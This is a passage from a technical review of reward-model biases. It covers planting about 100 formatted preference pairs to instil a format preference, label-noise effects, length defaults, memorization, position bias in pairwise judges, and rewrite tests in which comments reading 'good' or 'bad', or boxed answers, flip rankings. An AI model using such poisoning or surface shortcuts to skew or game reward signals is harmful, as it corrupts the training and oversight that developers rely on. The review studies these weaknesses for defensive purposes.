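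| Planted share of the data | Approximate number of pairs | Prefers the bold version | Prefers the list version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | – | 79.5% |

About 100 pairs raised the preference for lists by 20 points, and the next 900 added only eight. The preference for bold type rose slowly up to 250 pairs and then jumped by 22 points. With 200 test pairs, each figure could be off by up to seven points, so the large steps are real but some of the small ones may be noise.

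The planted pairs were less than 1% of the data, but they provided all the evidence about the format because the researchers had deleted every other pair that contained it. In the earlier formula for a linear reward model, θ = 2Σ⁻¹μ, the dose cancels out. If a share s of the pairs is planted, and the format differs by one unit in those pairs and in no others, then μ and Σ for the format both equal s, so the weight is 2 whatever s is. With the exact loss, the weight would grow without limit because the formatted version always wins. The dose presumably mattered in the experiment because training stopped after one pass through the data. At the smallest dose, most batches of 128 pairs contained no planted pairs.

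A hundred biased pairs would have much less effect on an ordinary dataset. Lists appear in roughly 30% of UltraFeedback responses, so thousands of other pairs would also influence what the reward model learns about lists.

The reverse experiment, removing a regularity, supports the same conclusion. A reward model trained with no formatted pairs deleted preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. After deletion, these figures were 57.5% and 51.0%. Zhang and colleagues infer from the 57.5% that some bias toward bold type survives deletion. But when they deleted pairs for both formats at once, the model preferred bold type 49.0% of the time, so the remaining bias in the other run may have been chance. Deleting both removed 57% of the pairs, and the model's accuracy on safety questions in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 83.1% to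 75.5%.

### Small imbalances in ordinary data

Real datasets rarely contain pairs that differ only in format, and their imbalances are usually slight. Zhang and colleagues also counted formats in existing datasets and tested published models with the same stripped-down pairs. FsfairX is a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on 700,000 pairs. Zephyr is a chatbot trained with DPO on a version of UltraFeedback, and its score is the implicit reward.

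| Format | FsfairX data: chosen / rejected responses with it | FsfairX prefers it | Zephyr data: chosen / rejected responses with it | Zephyr prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 2.4% / 1.7% | 95.5% | 3.2% / 2.6% | 37.5% |
| Lists | 15.0% / 10.8% | 68.5% | 34.5% / 27.9% | 50.0% |
| Emojis | 0.5% / 0.6% | 15.0% | 1.1% / 1.0% | 26.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.4% / 15.9% | 28.5% | 22.5% / 24.0% | 72.0% |
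| Links | 2.2% / 1.9% | 64.5% | 3.2% / 2.3% | 58.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.6% / 5.2% | 59.5% | 10.9% / 11.7% | 21.0% |

For FsfairX, the counts correctly predict the direction of all six preferences but not their strength. Bold type and lists are each about 1.4 times as common in chosen responses as in rejected ones, yet the model's preference for bold type is far stronger than its preference for lists.

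For Zephyr, the counts match the model's preferences only for links and affirmative tone. The model clearly prefers exclamation marks, even though they are rarer in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe its biases as consistent with its training data. An implicit reward may follow such counts less closely because it depends on the probabilities of particular words. The two models also differ in their base models and data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

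### Random errors shrink the margins first

Wu scrambled the labels in HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training pairs, by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of pairs. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting data, DeBERTa (86 million parameters, five runs per swap rate) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters, three runs per swap rate), and tested them all on the original labels.

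Accuracy barely changed when few labels were swapped. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at a 10% swap rate, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where it reached chance. The average reward margin shrank much sooner. Based on a curve fitted to the results, it halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

The Bradley–Terry model explains most of this. If labelers choose the better response with probability P, and a share s of the labels is swapped, the better response wins with probability

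(1 − s) · P + s · (1 − P).

If the better response wins P = 73% of comparisons and s = 20% of the labels are swapped at random, it wins 64% of the comparisons after swapping. The reward margin, which is the log-odds of winning, falls from 1 to 0.57, but the better response still has the higher reward, as it does at any swap rate below 50%. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward, so below that rate it falls only when the margins become too small to learn reliably from the available data.

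The same formula predicts that the margin should halve at a swap rate of 23.5% for pairs with an original margin of 1, and at 15% for pairs with a margin of 3. The predicted rate is never above 25%. DeBERTa's margin halved at 16.3%, which is in this range, but Gemma's halved at 32.6%, so Gemma's margins cannot simply reflect how often each response won. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more errors, which may be true, but the two models also differed in architecture and learning rate.

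A reward model's rankings can change considerably while its accuracy stays stable. With 10% of the labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels, although some rankings would probably change between any two training runs. Most of these changes had no net effect on accuracy because newly correct rankings offset newly incorrect ones.

Other studies found the same pattern in larger models. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped labels in four datasets and trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong, while the predicted probabilities cluster around 50%. But in their data, models trained with 30% of labels swapped kept only 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. For example, a model that kept 79% of a 70% peak would score about 55%,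 only 5 percentage points better than guessing.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on labels that record how strongly the labeler preferred one response over another. Replacing half the labels with random ones reduced accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. Shifting every label one step up or down the scale did not reduce accuracy, which was 84.6%. Errors about the strength of a preference seem to matter much less than errors about its direction.

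Randomly swapping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF makes about 16,000 of them wrong but lowers accuracy by less than a point, whereas about 100 planted pairs gave Zhang and colleagues' model a clear preference for lists. The random errors mostly cancel out, while the planted pairs all favored lists. The proportion of wrong labels in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to what the reward model will learn unless we also know what the errors have in common.

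### Swapping the close calls

Labelers presumably make more errors when two responses are close, so Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both kinds of model. DeBERTa's rankings differed from those of the clean model on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as with fully random labels. Swapping the largest-margin pairs changed 23% of rankings and left most of the margin intact.

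This is hard to reconcile with the loss function. Suppose 30% of pairs differ in quality by 2 units and the rest by 0.5, and that labelers always choose the better response. At the start of training, the gradient toward quality is proportional to the average difference, 0.3 · 2 + 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.95. Swapping the labels on the 2-unit pairs turns this into −0.25, so the model would start to prefer worse responses. Swapping the labels on the same number of 0.5-unit pairs only reduces it to 0.65.

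Real pairs differ in many features. The clear cases may involve features that hardly matter elsewhere, such as whether a response helps with a crime, so a model could learn the wrong preference for those pairs alone. Wu's description of the method also omits how the margins were computed. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that errors on close calls do the most damage.

### Scores that follow length when the labels are random

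Swapping half the labels at random leaves them with no information about what people prefer. Wu found that the scores still correlated with length, with a rank correlation of 0.39 across the 17,104 test responses.

The paper compares the correlation of 0.39 between score and length under random labels with a correlation of 0.16 under clean labels. But the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, and the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely score and length follow a straight line. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 at 30% swaps, then fell to 0.15 with random labels, when all the scores were close to zero. The Spearman correlation was highest with random labels. The order of the scores therefore depended more on length once the labels were useless, but the gap between 0.16 and 0.39 does not measure how much more.

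The most likely source of such a default is the model itself. A reward model usually starts as a language model with a new output layer, whose weights are often random. If the language model represents long and short texts differently, even random weights will give them different scores. Training on random labels may strengthen the effect. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2020) showed that image networks trained on random labels align their weights with the directions in which the images vary most. If responses vary widely in length, a similar alignment could make a reward model's scores depend on length.

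Neither mechanism explains why longer responses should score higher, because over many training runs, random weights and random labels should favor short responses as often as long ones. A consistent preference for long responses would have to come from something else, probably pretraining. Wu gives one correlation for each swap rate, not one for each run, so we can't tell how consistent the direction was across runs.

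The correlation also pools responses to different prompts. The labels don't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt, so part of the 0.39 could come from prompts that invite long answers and happen to get high scores. That part would not affect which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. A better test would count how often the longer response in each pair scores higher.

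*Beyond Binary Preferences* provides some evidence that a reward model can favor an elaborate style even when its training labels are random. The paper tested models on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the correct response has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard ones. After training on random labels, the model was right on 54.2% of easy pairs and 37.1% of hard ones. With the original labels, the gap was much wider, at 86.2% and 41.8%. The random-label result comes from a single training run, and another run might have favored the plain style.

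Singhal and colleagues found that reward models still favored longer responses after the training data was balanced for length. They tracked the margin of each training pair over several epochs and found that the longer response won in most of the pairs the model learned easily. When the model was confidently wrong, it had usually preferred the longer response. They conclude that easy features such as length can dominate because reward models struggle to learn deeper ones.

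A weak default matters more for best-of-N sampling than for a KL-penalized policy. When all the scores are close to zero, the policy will hardly change, but best-of-N sampling still picks the highest score, however small the margin.

### The same labels on different base models

If a reward model's preferences come partly from its underlying language model, changing the language model should change those preferences even when the labels stay the same. As described earlier, Christian and colleagues found such a change. Their Llama-based reward models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, and their Gemma-based ones to words about relationships.

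The same difference appears in ten published reward models. For questions about the best thing in the world, the ten highest-scoring words in the Gemma-based models included, on average, five about relationships and none about achievement. In the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 about achievement. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models were not simply giving certain words high scores whatever the question.

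To see how the labels change these preferences, Christian and colleagues saved each model every 1,000 steps during training on the roughly 77,000 pairs of the Skywork dataset. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint, then narrowed as the Gemma model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama model raised its scores for words such as "families". The gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training, after roughly 50,000 pairs.

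Other training runs used 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The earlier figure of roughly 100,000 pairs for closing most of the gap comes from these runs. It is only a rough threshold because it rests on a handful of runs and one kind of value. The experiments also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might erase more of what the language model had already learned.

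The design isolates the effect of the base model well because the runs differed only in their base model. Its weakness is that it measures scores for one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing ever, which are rare in preference datasets. The labels therefore do little to constrain these scores, and the base model can influence them unusually strongly. Its influence could be much smaller for comparisons that the data cover well, such as those between an accurate and an inaccurate explanation.

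### What reward models have to memorize

Planted pairs show what a reward model can learn, but not which regularities it learns from ordinary data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) kept the original labels and varied which labelers' pairs each model trained on. They trained 25 reward models from Llama-3.2-1B for each of two datasets, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community Alignment (137,000 pairs). Each labeler's pairs were in the training data for 20 of the 25 models and left out for the other five.

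The memorization score of a pair is the average probability that the models give the chosen response when they trained on the pair, minus the average when they did not. If the averages are 90% and 40%, the score is 50 points, and the models could get the pair right only by memorizing it. A pair with averages of 90% and 88% needs almost no memorization, because the models can work out the answer from other pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues then looked for features of the pairs that predict these averages.

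In PRISM, the best predictor was which chatbots had written the two responses. The reward models' inputs didn't include the chatbots' names, but the models evidently detected their styles, and the models' ranking of the 21 chatbots closely matched the labelers'. When a labeler rejected a response from a generally popular chatbot, the models did much worse on that pair unless they had trained on it. This is the shortcut described earlier, in which a reward model learns to score a generator's style, and here it arose without any position bias. The shortcut has some value because better chatbots write better answers on average. It fails when a popular chatbot gives a bad answer, and it would also fail if a policy copied the style without the quality.

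Community Alignment has no such cue because one chatbot wrote all the responses. On this dataset, the models did unusually badly on held-out pairs from labelers with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these labelers came from a second round of recruitment, which the dataset's creators added to include more people without higher education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these labelers did not differ from the others in their English or the topics they discussed, and concluded that the models memorized a trait of the labelers.

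A simpler possible explanation is that the people in the second round often chose at random. No model could predict random choices, so memorizing them would be the only way to lower the loss, and memorization scores would be high. The scores show that these labelers were not interchangeable with the others, but not whether their preferences were different or only weaker.

Length had a different effect. The models relied heavily on length and complexity when judging pairs they had not seen, and did well when the labeler had chosen the longer response. When the labeler had chosen the shorter one, the models often had to memorize the pair. In PRISM, the chosen response in the pairs with the highest memorization scores was often very brief, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models readily predicted that a labeler would choose a response that did what the user asked, but had to memorize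 cases in which the labeler preferred a refusal. Flattery and other forms of sycophancy explained little in either dataset.

This pattern matters for evaluation because a reward model that has memorized the exceptions can appear to handle length sensibly on its training data but default to scoring the longer response higher on new pairs.

The models also memorized pairs in which the labeler had a strong preference. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful, because general rules should be enough to predict clear cases. The training loss for PRISM included the difference between the labeler's two ratings, so the strength of the preference directly affected what the models learned. But the same pattern appeared with Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term.

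Because labelers were held out at random, the memorization scores are trustworthy, though noisy, since only five models were trained without each pair. The links between the scores and particular features are correlations, as Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge. For example, longer responses may also be more complete, and the study never varied length and completeness separately. The models trained for three epochs, but their accuracy on new pairs peaked after one, then fell from 65% to 63% in PRISM and from 72% to 69% in Community Alignment. A developer who stopped at the peak would probably get a model that memorized less.

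### Whether size changes the results

The reward models in these training experiments have between 86 million and 8 billion parameters, while Wu puts typical production models at 7 to 70 billion or more. The few comparisons across sizes have mixed results. Gemma kept its margins at higher swap rates than the much smaller DeBERTa did. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated part of their study with a 3-billion-parameter model and found slightly more memorization, hardly any improvement on new pairs, and reliance on the same features.

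Inherited preferences may be stronger in larger models. Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma language models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, on how likely they were to name "freedom" or "love" as the greatest thing ever. Llama leaned more toward "freedom" in all 21 comparisons, and the difference generally grew with size. These were chat models, not reward models, so the result concerns only the starting point for reward training. A larger reward model might also learn more from each preference pair, which would help it overcome an inherited preference but could also make it learn a planted one faster. Zhang and colleagues planted their pairs at only one model size, so their experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

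## Order-swap tests of models that read both responses

Unlike a scalar reward model, a pairwise judge has to learn that the order of the two responses is irrelevant. Researchers test whether it has by giving it every pair twice, once in each order, and comparing the verdicts.

### What the test measures

If the judge has to pick a winner, each pair has three possible outcomes: the same response wins both times, whichever response comes first wins both times, or whichever comes second does. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the same response wins both times. The judge's lean is the share in which the first position wins both times minus the share in which the second does. The table shows three imaginary judges with 100 pairs each.

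| Judge | Same response wins both times | First position wins both times | Second position wins both times | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Erratic | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| First-leaning | 80 | 20 | 0 | +20 |

The erratic judge is no more consistent than a coin toss, even though it favors neither position. Swapping the responses changes far fewer of the first-leaning judge's verdicts, despite that judge's obvious position bias.

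Suppose the judge's log-odds for a response are its margin over the other response, plus a bonus if it comes first or minus the bonus if it comes second. If the ten-minute egg answer has a margin of 1 and the bonus is 0.5, it wins in both orders. If the bonus is 1.5, it wins by 2.5 when it comes first and loses by 0.5 when it comes second. The verdict changes with the order only when the bonus is larger than the margin. The bonus may also favor the first position in some pairs and the second in others, so that it cancels in the average but can still change individual verdicts. The same judge will look more consistent on a test with easy pairs, because their margins are larger.

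Random variation can look like position bias too. Many judges sample their verdicts, so they may answer the same question differently on another run. A judge that picks the ten-minute answer 70% of the time in either order has no position bias, but its verdicts in the two orders will still differ 42% of the time. Separating the two effects requires running each order more than once.

### Results for recent judges

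Wang and colleagues reported that 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude as judges found position bias ranging from 25% to 75%. Those models are long obsolete. *PRIMEAPE*, from November 2026, tested twelve judges released in 2024 and 2025, none among today's strongest models. The judges compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, and could declare a tie. The position score in the table is an average over both orders, counting +1 when the judge picks the response shown first, −1 when it picks the second and 0 for a tie.

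| Judge | Position score | First position wins both times | Second position wins both times | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | +0.19 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
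| Average of all twelve | +0.14 | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B have almost the same position score, but Claude changed 13% of its verdicts while Qwen changed 32%. LLaMA-3.3-70B clearly favors the first response but kept slightly more of its verdicts than Qwen3-32B.

The average consistency of 64.8% might have been higher in a test without ties, because only about 19% of verdicts switched from one response to the other, while about 16% moved to or from a tie. Three small models that often failed to give a readable verdict also lower the average, which is 73% without them. Some of the changes may be random, because each judge ran only once per order.

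Another way to report the test is to compare a judge's accuracy in the two orders. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for several pairwise judges, including its own, Rubric-ARM, which writes a list of criteria and then applies it. RRM-7B and RM-R1-7B are earlier judges that reason in writing before they decide.

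| Judge and benchmark | Benchmark's own order | Reversed order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B, ordinary chat | 73.9% | 82.1% | 77.7% |
| RRM-7B, precise instructions | 29.6% | 75.8% | 51.0% |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version), precise instructions | 54.8% | 50.4% | 55.2% |
| Rubric-ARM, precise instructions | 71.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

On PPE-IFEval, a benchmark of precise instructions, reversing the order of the responses changed RRM-7B's accuracy by 46.2 percentage points. Accuracy changes only when verdicts change, so at least 46% of the model's verdicts must have depended on the order. With random order, the model did no better than guessing, but a test using only the reversed order would have shown 75.8% accuracy.

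RRM-7B's order gap was much smaller on ordinary chat, where it usually picked the better response. This fits the idea that position decides the choice when the margin is small. But RM-R1-7B also scored close to chance on precise instructions and had only a small order gap, so a judge that can't tell two responses apart doesn't necessarily choose by position.

Rubric-ARM's accuracy varied with response order by an average of only 1.3 points across six benchmarks. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because swapping the order can correct some verdicts and make others wrong, and these changes cancel in the accuracy, just as opposite position biases cancel in a position score. The figures are also noisy. A second version of RM-R1-7B scored 79.0% and 70.6% in the two fixed orders of one benchmark but 69.7% in random order, about five points below their average.

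### Judges that read one response and a list

A judge can have a position bias even when it reads only one response. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that score a response from 1 to 5 using a rubric that describes each score. They presented the five options in ten orders, with each score appearing in each position twice. A judge that ignored position would pick each position 20% of the time. When scoring news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the last 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%.

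These shifts affect which response wins. The judges scored four candidate responses per prompt, first with the score options always listed from 1 to 5 and then with the scores averaged over the ten orders. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall lean, yet its top candidate changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

Some of these changes in the winner may come from breaking ties rather than from order. A judge using a single order returns whole numbers, so several candidates can share the top score, and averaging over ten orders will separate them. The result matters for best-of-N selection either way, because the selected response depends on a detail of the prompt unrelated to quality.

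When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion within the list also changed its average score, by up to 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

### Where the bias comes from

A judge can learn a position preference from unbalanced training data. If the chosen response always came first, the judge could fit every label without reading either response. Real imbalances are usually smaller. A judge trained on HelpSteer2-Preference in its original order could learn the dataset's slight preference for the second response, but a bonus of 0.13 for that position would change verdicts only when the two responses were nearly equal.

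The prompt can also affect the bias. In the rubric experiments, rewriting the list of options as ordinary prose increased the bias by about a fifth, and adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by a third. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, and no version of the prompt removed the bias. The direction of the bias also depends on the model. Judges in the rubric experiments favored different positions when given the same prompt. In *PRIMEAPE*, where the judges shared a prompt in each language, GPT-5 favored the second response while most of the others favored the first.

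Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, attribute the bias to the pretrained weights that a judge starts from. They did not test this, but it is plausible because language models process earlier and later text differently. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had not trained, 1,000 pairs of creative-writing responses in both orders. It scored the first response higher about 60% of the time. This bias could have arisen in pretraining or in the later training that turned the model into a chatbot.

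### Remedies during training

Random order and flipped copies both work by making a position preference costly. Suppose a judge gives the chosen response a margin of m and the first position a bonus of b. If it trains on the pair in both orders, with the label flipped to match, its average loss is

−½ · [log σ(m + b) + log σ(m − b)].

At a margin of 1, the loss averaged over both orders is 0.31 with no bonus for the first response and 0.41 with a bonus of 1. If the chosen response always came first, the same bonus would lower the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. Randomizing the order has the same effect on average as adding flipped copies, but the judge is trained on each pair in only one order, so in a small dataset the chosen response could come first more often for some kinds of prompt by chance.

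Wang and colleagues trained a pairwise judge, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, to write a justification and then name the better response. When they left order-flipped copies of the response pairs out of the training data, its accuracy fell from 82.2% to 76.1% on Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench with the closest chat comparisons. Overall accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 86.8%, and accuracy on ordinary chat and on reasoning rose by about one percentage point.

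The researchers attribute the benefit of flipped copies to reduced position bias. The large drop on close comparisons fits this explanation if position matters most when margins are small. But flipped copies also double the number of training examples, which could help on its own when the dataset has fewer than 7,000 pairs. An order-swap test of both versions of the judge would show how much of the gain came from consistency.

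Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance combined flipped copies with a penalty on inconsistent verdicts. Their judge answers yes or no when asked whether one response is better than another. The penalty is 0.1 times the squared difference between the probability the judge gives a response when it comes first and the probability it gives the same response when it comes second. For the earlier judge, which gave the ten-minute answer a probability of 80% when it came first and 60% when it came second, the penalty is 0.1 · 0.2² = 0.004, compared with an ordinary loss of about 0.37. The researchers kept the penalty small to allow some difference between positions. The flipped copies probably had most of the effect, but no experiment separates the two.

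On data resembling its training data, the ByteDance judge was right on 68.3% of pairs in one order and 68.4% in the other. On unfamiliar prompts, the figures were 74.4% and 70.5%, which suggests that its learned consistency did not fully carry over. Some verdicts depended on the order even on familiar data, where averaging the two orders raised accuracy to 69.5%. This would be impossible if the verdicts always agreed. A scalar reward model reached 65.8% on the same data, so reading both responses together can be worthwhile despite the position bias. On RewardBench, the two kinds of model were about equal.

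In *Writing-Zero*, a paper from Alibaba, reinforcement learning reduced the judge's position bias. The judge earned a reward for scoring the response known to be better higher than the other, and the training data contained each pair in both orders. Over training, the share of verdicts for the first response settled at about 50%, but it still varied from batch to batch. To reduce this variation, Jia and colleagues reweighted the judge's correct verdicts. If 60 of 100 verdicts in a batch favored the first response, correct verdicts for the first response counted 0.8 times as much as usual and those for the second counted 1.2 times as much.

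They write that the variance should ideally approach zero. For a consistent judge, that is true only if each batch contains both copies of every pair. Otherwise, the better response will come first more often in some batches than in others, and even a perfect judge's share will vary. Some of the remaining variance could therefore be harmless. A mean of 50% doesn't prove that a judge is consistent either, since the erratic judge in the first table has the same mean.

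Rubric-ARM's reinforcement learning used randomly ordered responses, and Xu and colleagues credit this for its small order gap, which averages 1.3 points compared with 22.1 for RRM-7B. But Rubric-RM, an earlier judge of the same type that learned only by imitating examples, already had an average gap of 2.5 points. Most of Rubric-ARM's advantage over RRM-7B may therefore come from something other than random order, such as the written criteria or the base model.

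### Averaging when the judge is in use

A developer can average the judge's outputs over both orders, however the judge was trained. The ByteDance team used the averaged probability as the reward for its policy, so a response compared with an identical one always scored 50%. Rubric-ARM returns a verdict rather than a probability, and its developers averaged the two verdicts. A response received a reward of 1 if it won in both orders, ½ if it won in only one, and 0 if it lost in both.

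When Rubric-ARM was used to label pairs for DPO, every pair on which its verdicts in the two orders disagreed was instead discarded. Discarding can remove much of the data. Jia and colleagues kept only the pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders, which left 500 of the original 1,000. Such filtering also removes close pairs more often than clear ones, so the remaining data contain less information about small differences in quality.

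With a rubric, there are more orders to average over, but a few give most of the benefit. Averaging over three orders produced 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders produced, and five orders produced 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times produced only 8%, so most of the benefit came from varying the order rather than taking more readings. The improvement was concentrated in judges with a strong initial bias.

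### Scalar models and lists in the prompt

Scalar reward models can favor an answer because of its place in a list. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models in *One Bias After Another*, using prompts that asked a question and ended with a list of possible answers, such as "The answer is either w, x, y, or z." Each model scored each answer as a separate response. The researchers then moved the correct answer from first to last in the list and measured how often it still received the highest score.

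A model can be antisymmetric and still have this bias, because antisymmetry concerns swapping the two responses, not the options in the prompt. Suppose a user asks, "Should I boil an egg for ten minutes or four?" The ten-minute answer is correct, with a true margin of 1, and the model adds 1.5 to the score of whichever answer the user mentions first. The model's margin for the ten-minute answer is then 2.5. If the user asks, "Should I boil an egg for four minutes or ten?", that margin is −0.5. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the margin exactly for either question, so the model is antisymmetric on both. But reordering the options changes the prompt, and nothing in the form of the model links its scores for one prompt to its scores for another. The bonus also doesn't cancel, as a constant added to every response would, because only one of the two answers gets it.

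The labels are unlikely to correct this either. As Fein and colleagues point out, reward models rarely train on multiple-choice questions, and a preference dataset would need to repeat a question with its options in different orders to show that the order is irrelevant.

All five models had some position bias. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, favored the last answer, and the other four favored the first. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the two positions, in percentage points, before and after a correction.

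| Reward model | Gap on grade-school math, before / after | Average gap on four datasets, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.2 / 8.7 | 23.3 / 12.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 24.3 / 19.1 | 7.3 / 6.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 18.2 / 16.2 | 7.7 / 7.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.5 / 2.5 | 5.8 / 4.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 4.4 / 2.4 | 9.6 / 8.9 |

The Skywork models went through the same reward training but started from different language models. On math, the one built on Llama had a far larger gap than the two built on Qwen, and the other Llama-based model also had a large gap, so the bias may come partly from the base model. But on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Llama-8B had no gap and Skywork-Qwen-8B had a 9.5-point gap. The subject of the question therefore matters at least as much as the base model.

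For the correction, Fein and colleagues recorded the model's final internal representation, a vector h, for correct answers listed first and for the same answers listed last. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents list position. They then replaced h with

h − (p·h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p, before the model computed its score. This requires a few hundred example questions and no retraining.

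The correction removes only the part of the bias that a single direction captures. For DeBERTa, it removed most of the gap on math and on a set of trivia questions but little on the other two datasets. Gains for the newer models were mostly small, and in a few cases the gap grew, for example from 3.3 to 5.5 points for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on general-knowledge questions. With multiple-choice options labeled A to D, the correction did nothing for Skywork-Llama-8B. It did little harm to the four newer models, whose accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, changed by less than a point.

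## Rewriting tests: paraphrase, length and style

A scalar reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't favor a response for coming first. It can still favor one wording of an answer over another. Researchers test for this by changing both responses in ways that shouldn't matter and checking whether the model still ranks them the same way. They also change one surface feature of a single response, such as its length, and measure how much the score changes.

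A model can pass one test and fail the other. If it adds a point to any answer formatted as a list, reformatting both egg answers doesn't change their ranking, but reformatting only the four-minute answer could raise its score to match the ten-minute answer's. A model whose scores vary erratically with wording may show no average preference for any feature and still change many of its rankings when answers are reworded.

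### Changing both responses

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the response pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways. Some alterations follow a template, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise with typos, paraphrases written by Meta's Llama-3-70B, or letters swapped for identical-looking ones from other alphabets. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. The ten models tested, seven scalar reward models and three pairwise judges, were among the best on RewardBench in December 2024.

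The researchers mainly compared rankings, not scores. Wrapping a response in quotation marks arguably makes its style worse, which would justify a lower score. But if both responses are wrapped in quotation marks, the better one should still rank higher.

| Alteration | Skywork-Llama-8B (scalar) | InternLM2-20B (scalar) | Skywork-Critic-70B (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 93% → 92% |
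| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Comment "bad" on every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| "Bad" on the correct program, "good" on the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
| Answer formats swapped in math solutions | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |

The two rows about code comments show how much a ranking test can miss. These models respond strongly to the words "good" and "bad" in a comment, but the effect cancels out when both programs have the same comment.

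As in the order-swap tests, a change in accuracy is a net figure, because pairs that a model newly ranks correctly offset those it newly gets wrong. The accuracy of one scalar model, QRM-Llama-8B, rose from 71% to 83% after the researchers appended empty phrases such as "and true is true" to the prompt and both responses. Its rankings therefore depended on the empty text. Wu and colleagues also found that some alterations changed scores substantially but barely affected accuracy.

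Not all 28 alterations are fair tests of invariance. One encodes the prompt by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet. A model that can't decode the question can't judge the answers, so its errors on this test are weak evidence of whether it relies on shortcuts.

### Correct answers in boxes

The math result has an unusually clear cause in how the answers are formatted. In every math pair in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box made with a LaTeX typesetting command, while the wrong solution puts its answer under a heading that reads "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning or the answers, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

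As with a position bonus, the swap reverses a ranking when the reward for the box exceeds the correct solution's lead from everything else. This model's ranking must have reversed on at least a fifth of the math pairs. As this account predicts, correct solutions lost reward and wrong ones gained it.

The benchmark has the same flaw as the four quiz pairs, in which the correct answer was always longer. A model that only looked for a box would score 100% on the original math pairs and 0% after the swap. High accuracy on the original pairs therefore can't show that a model checks the mathematics.

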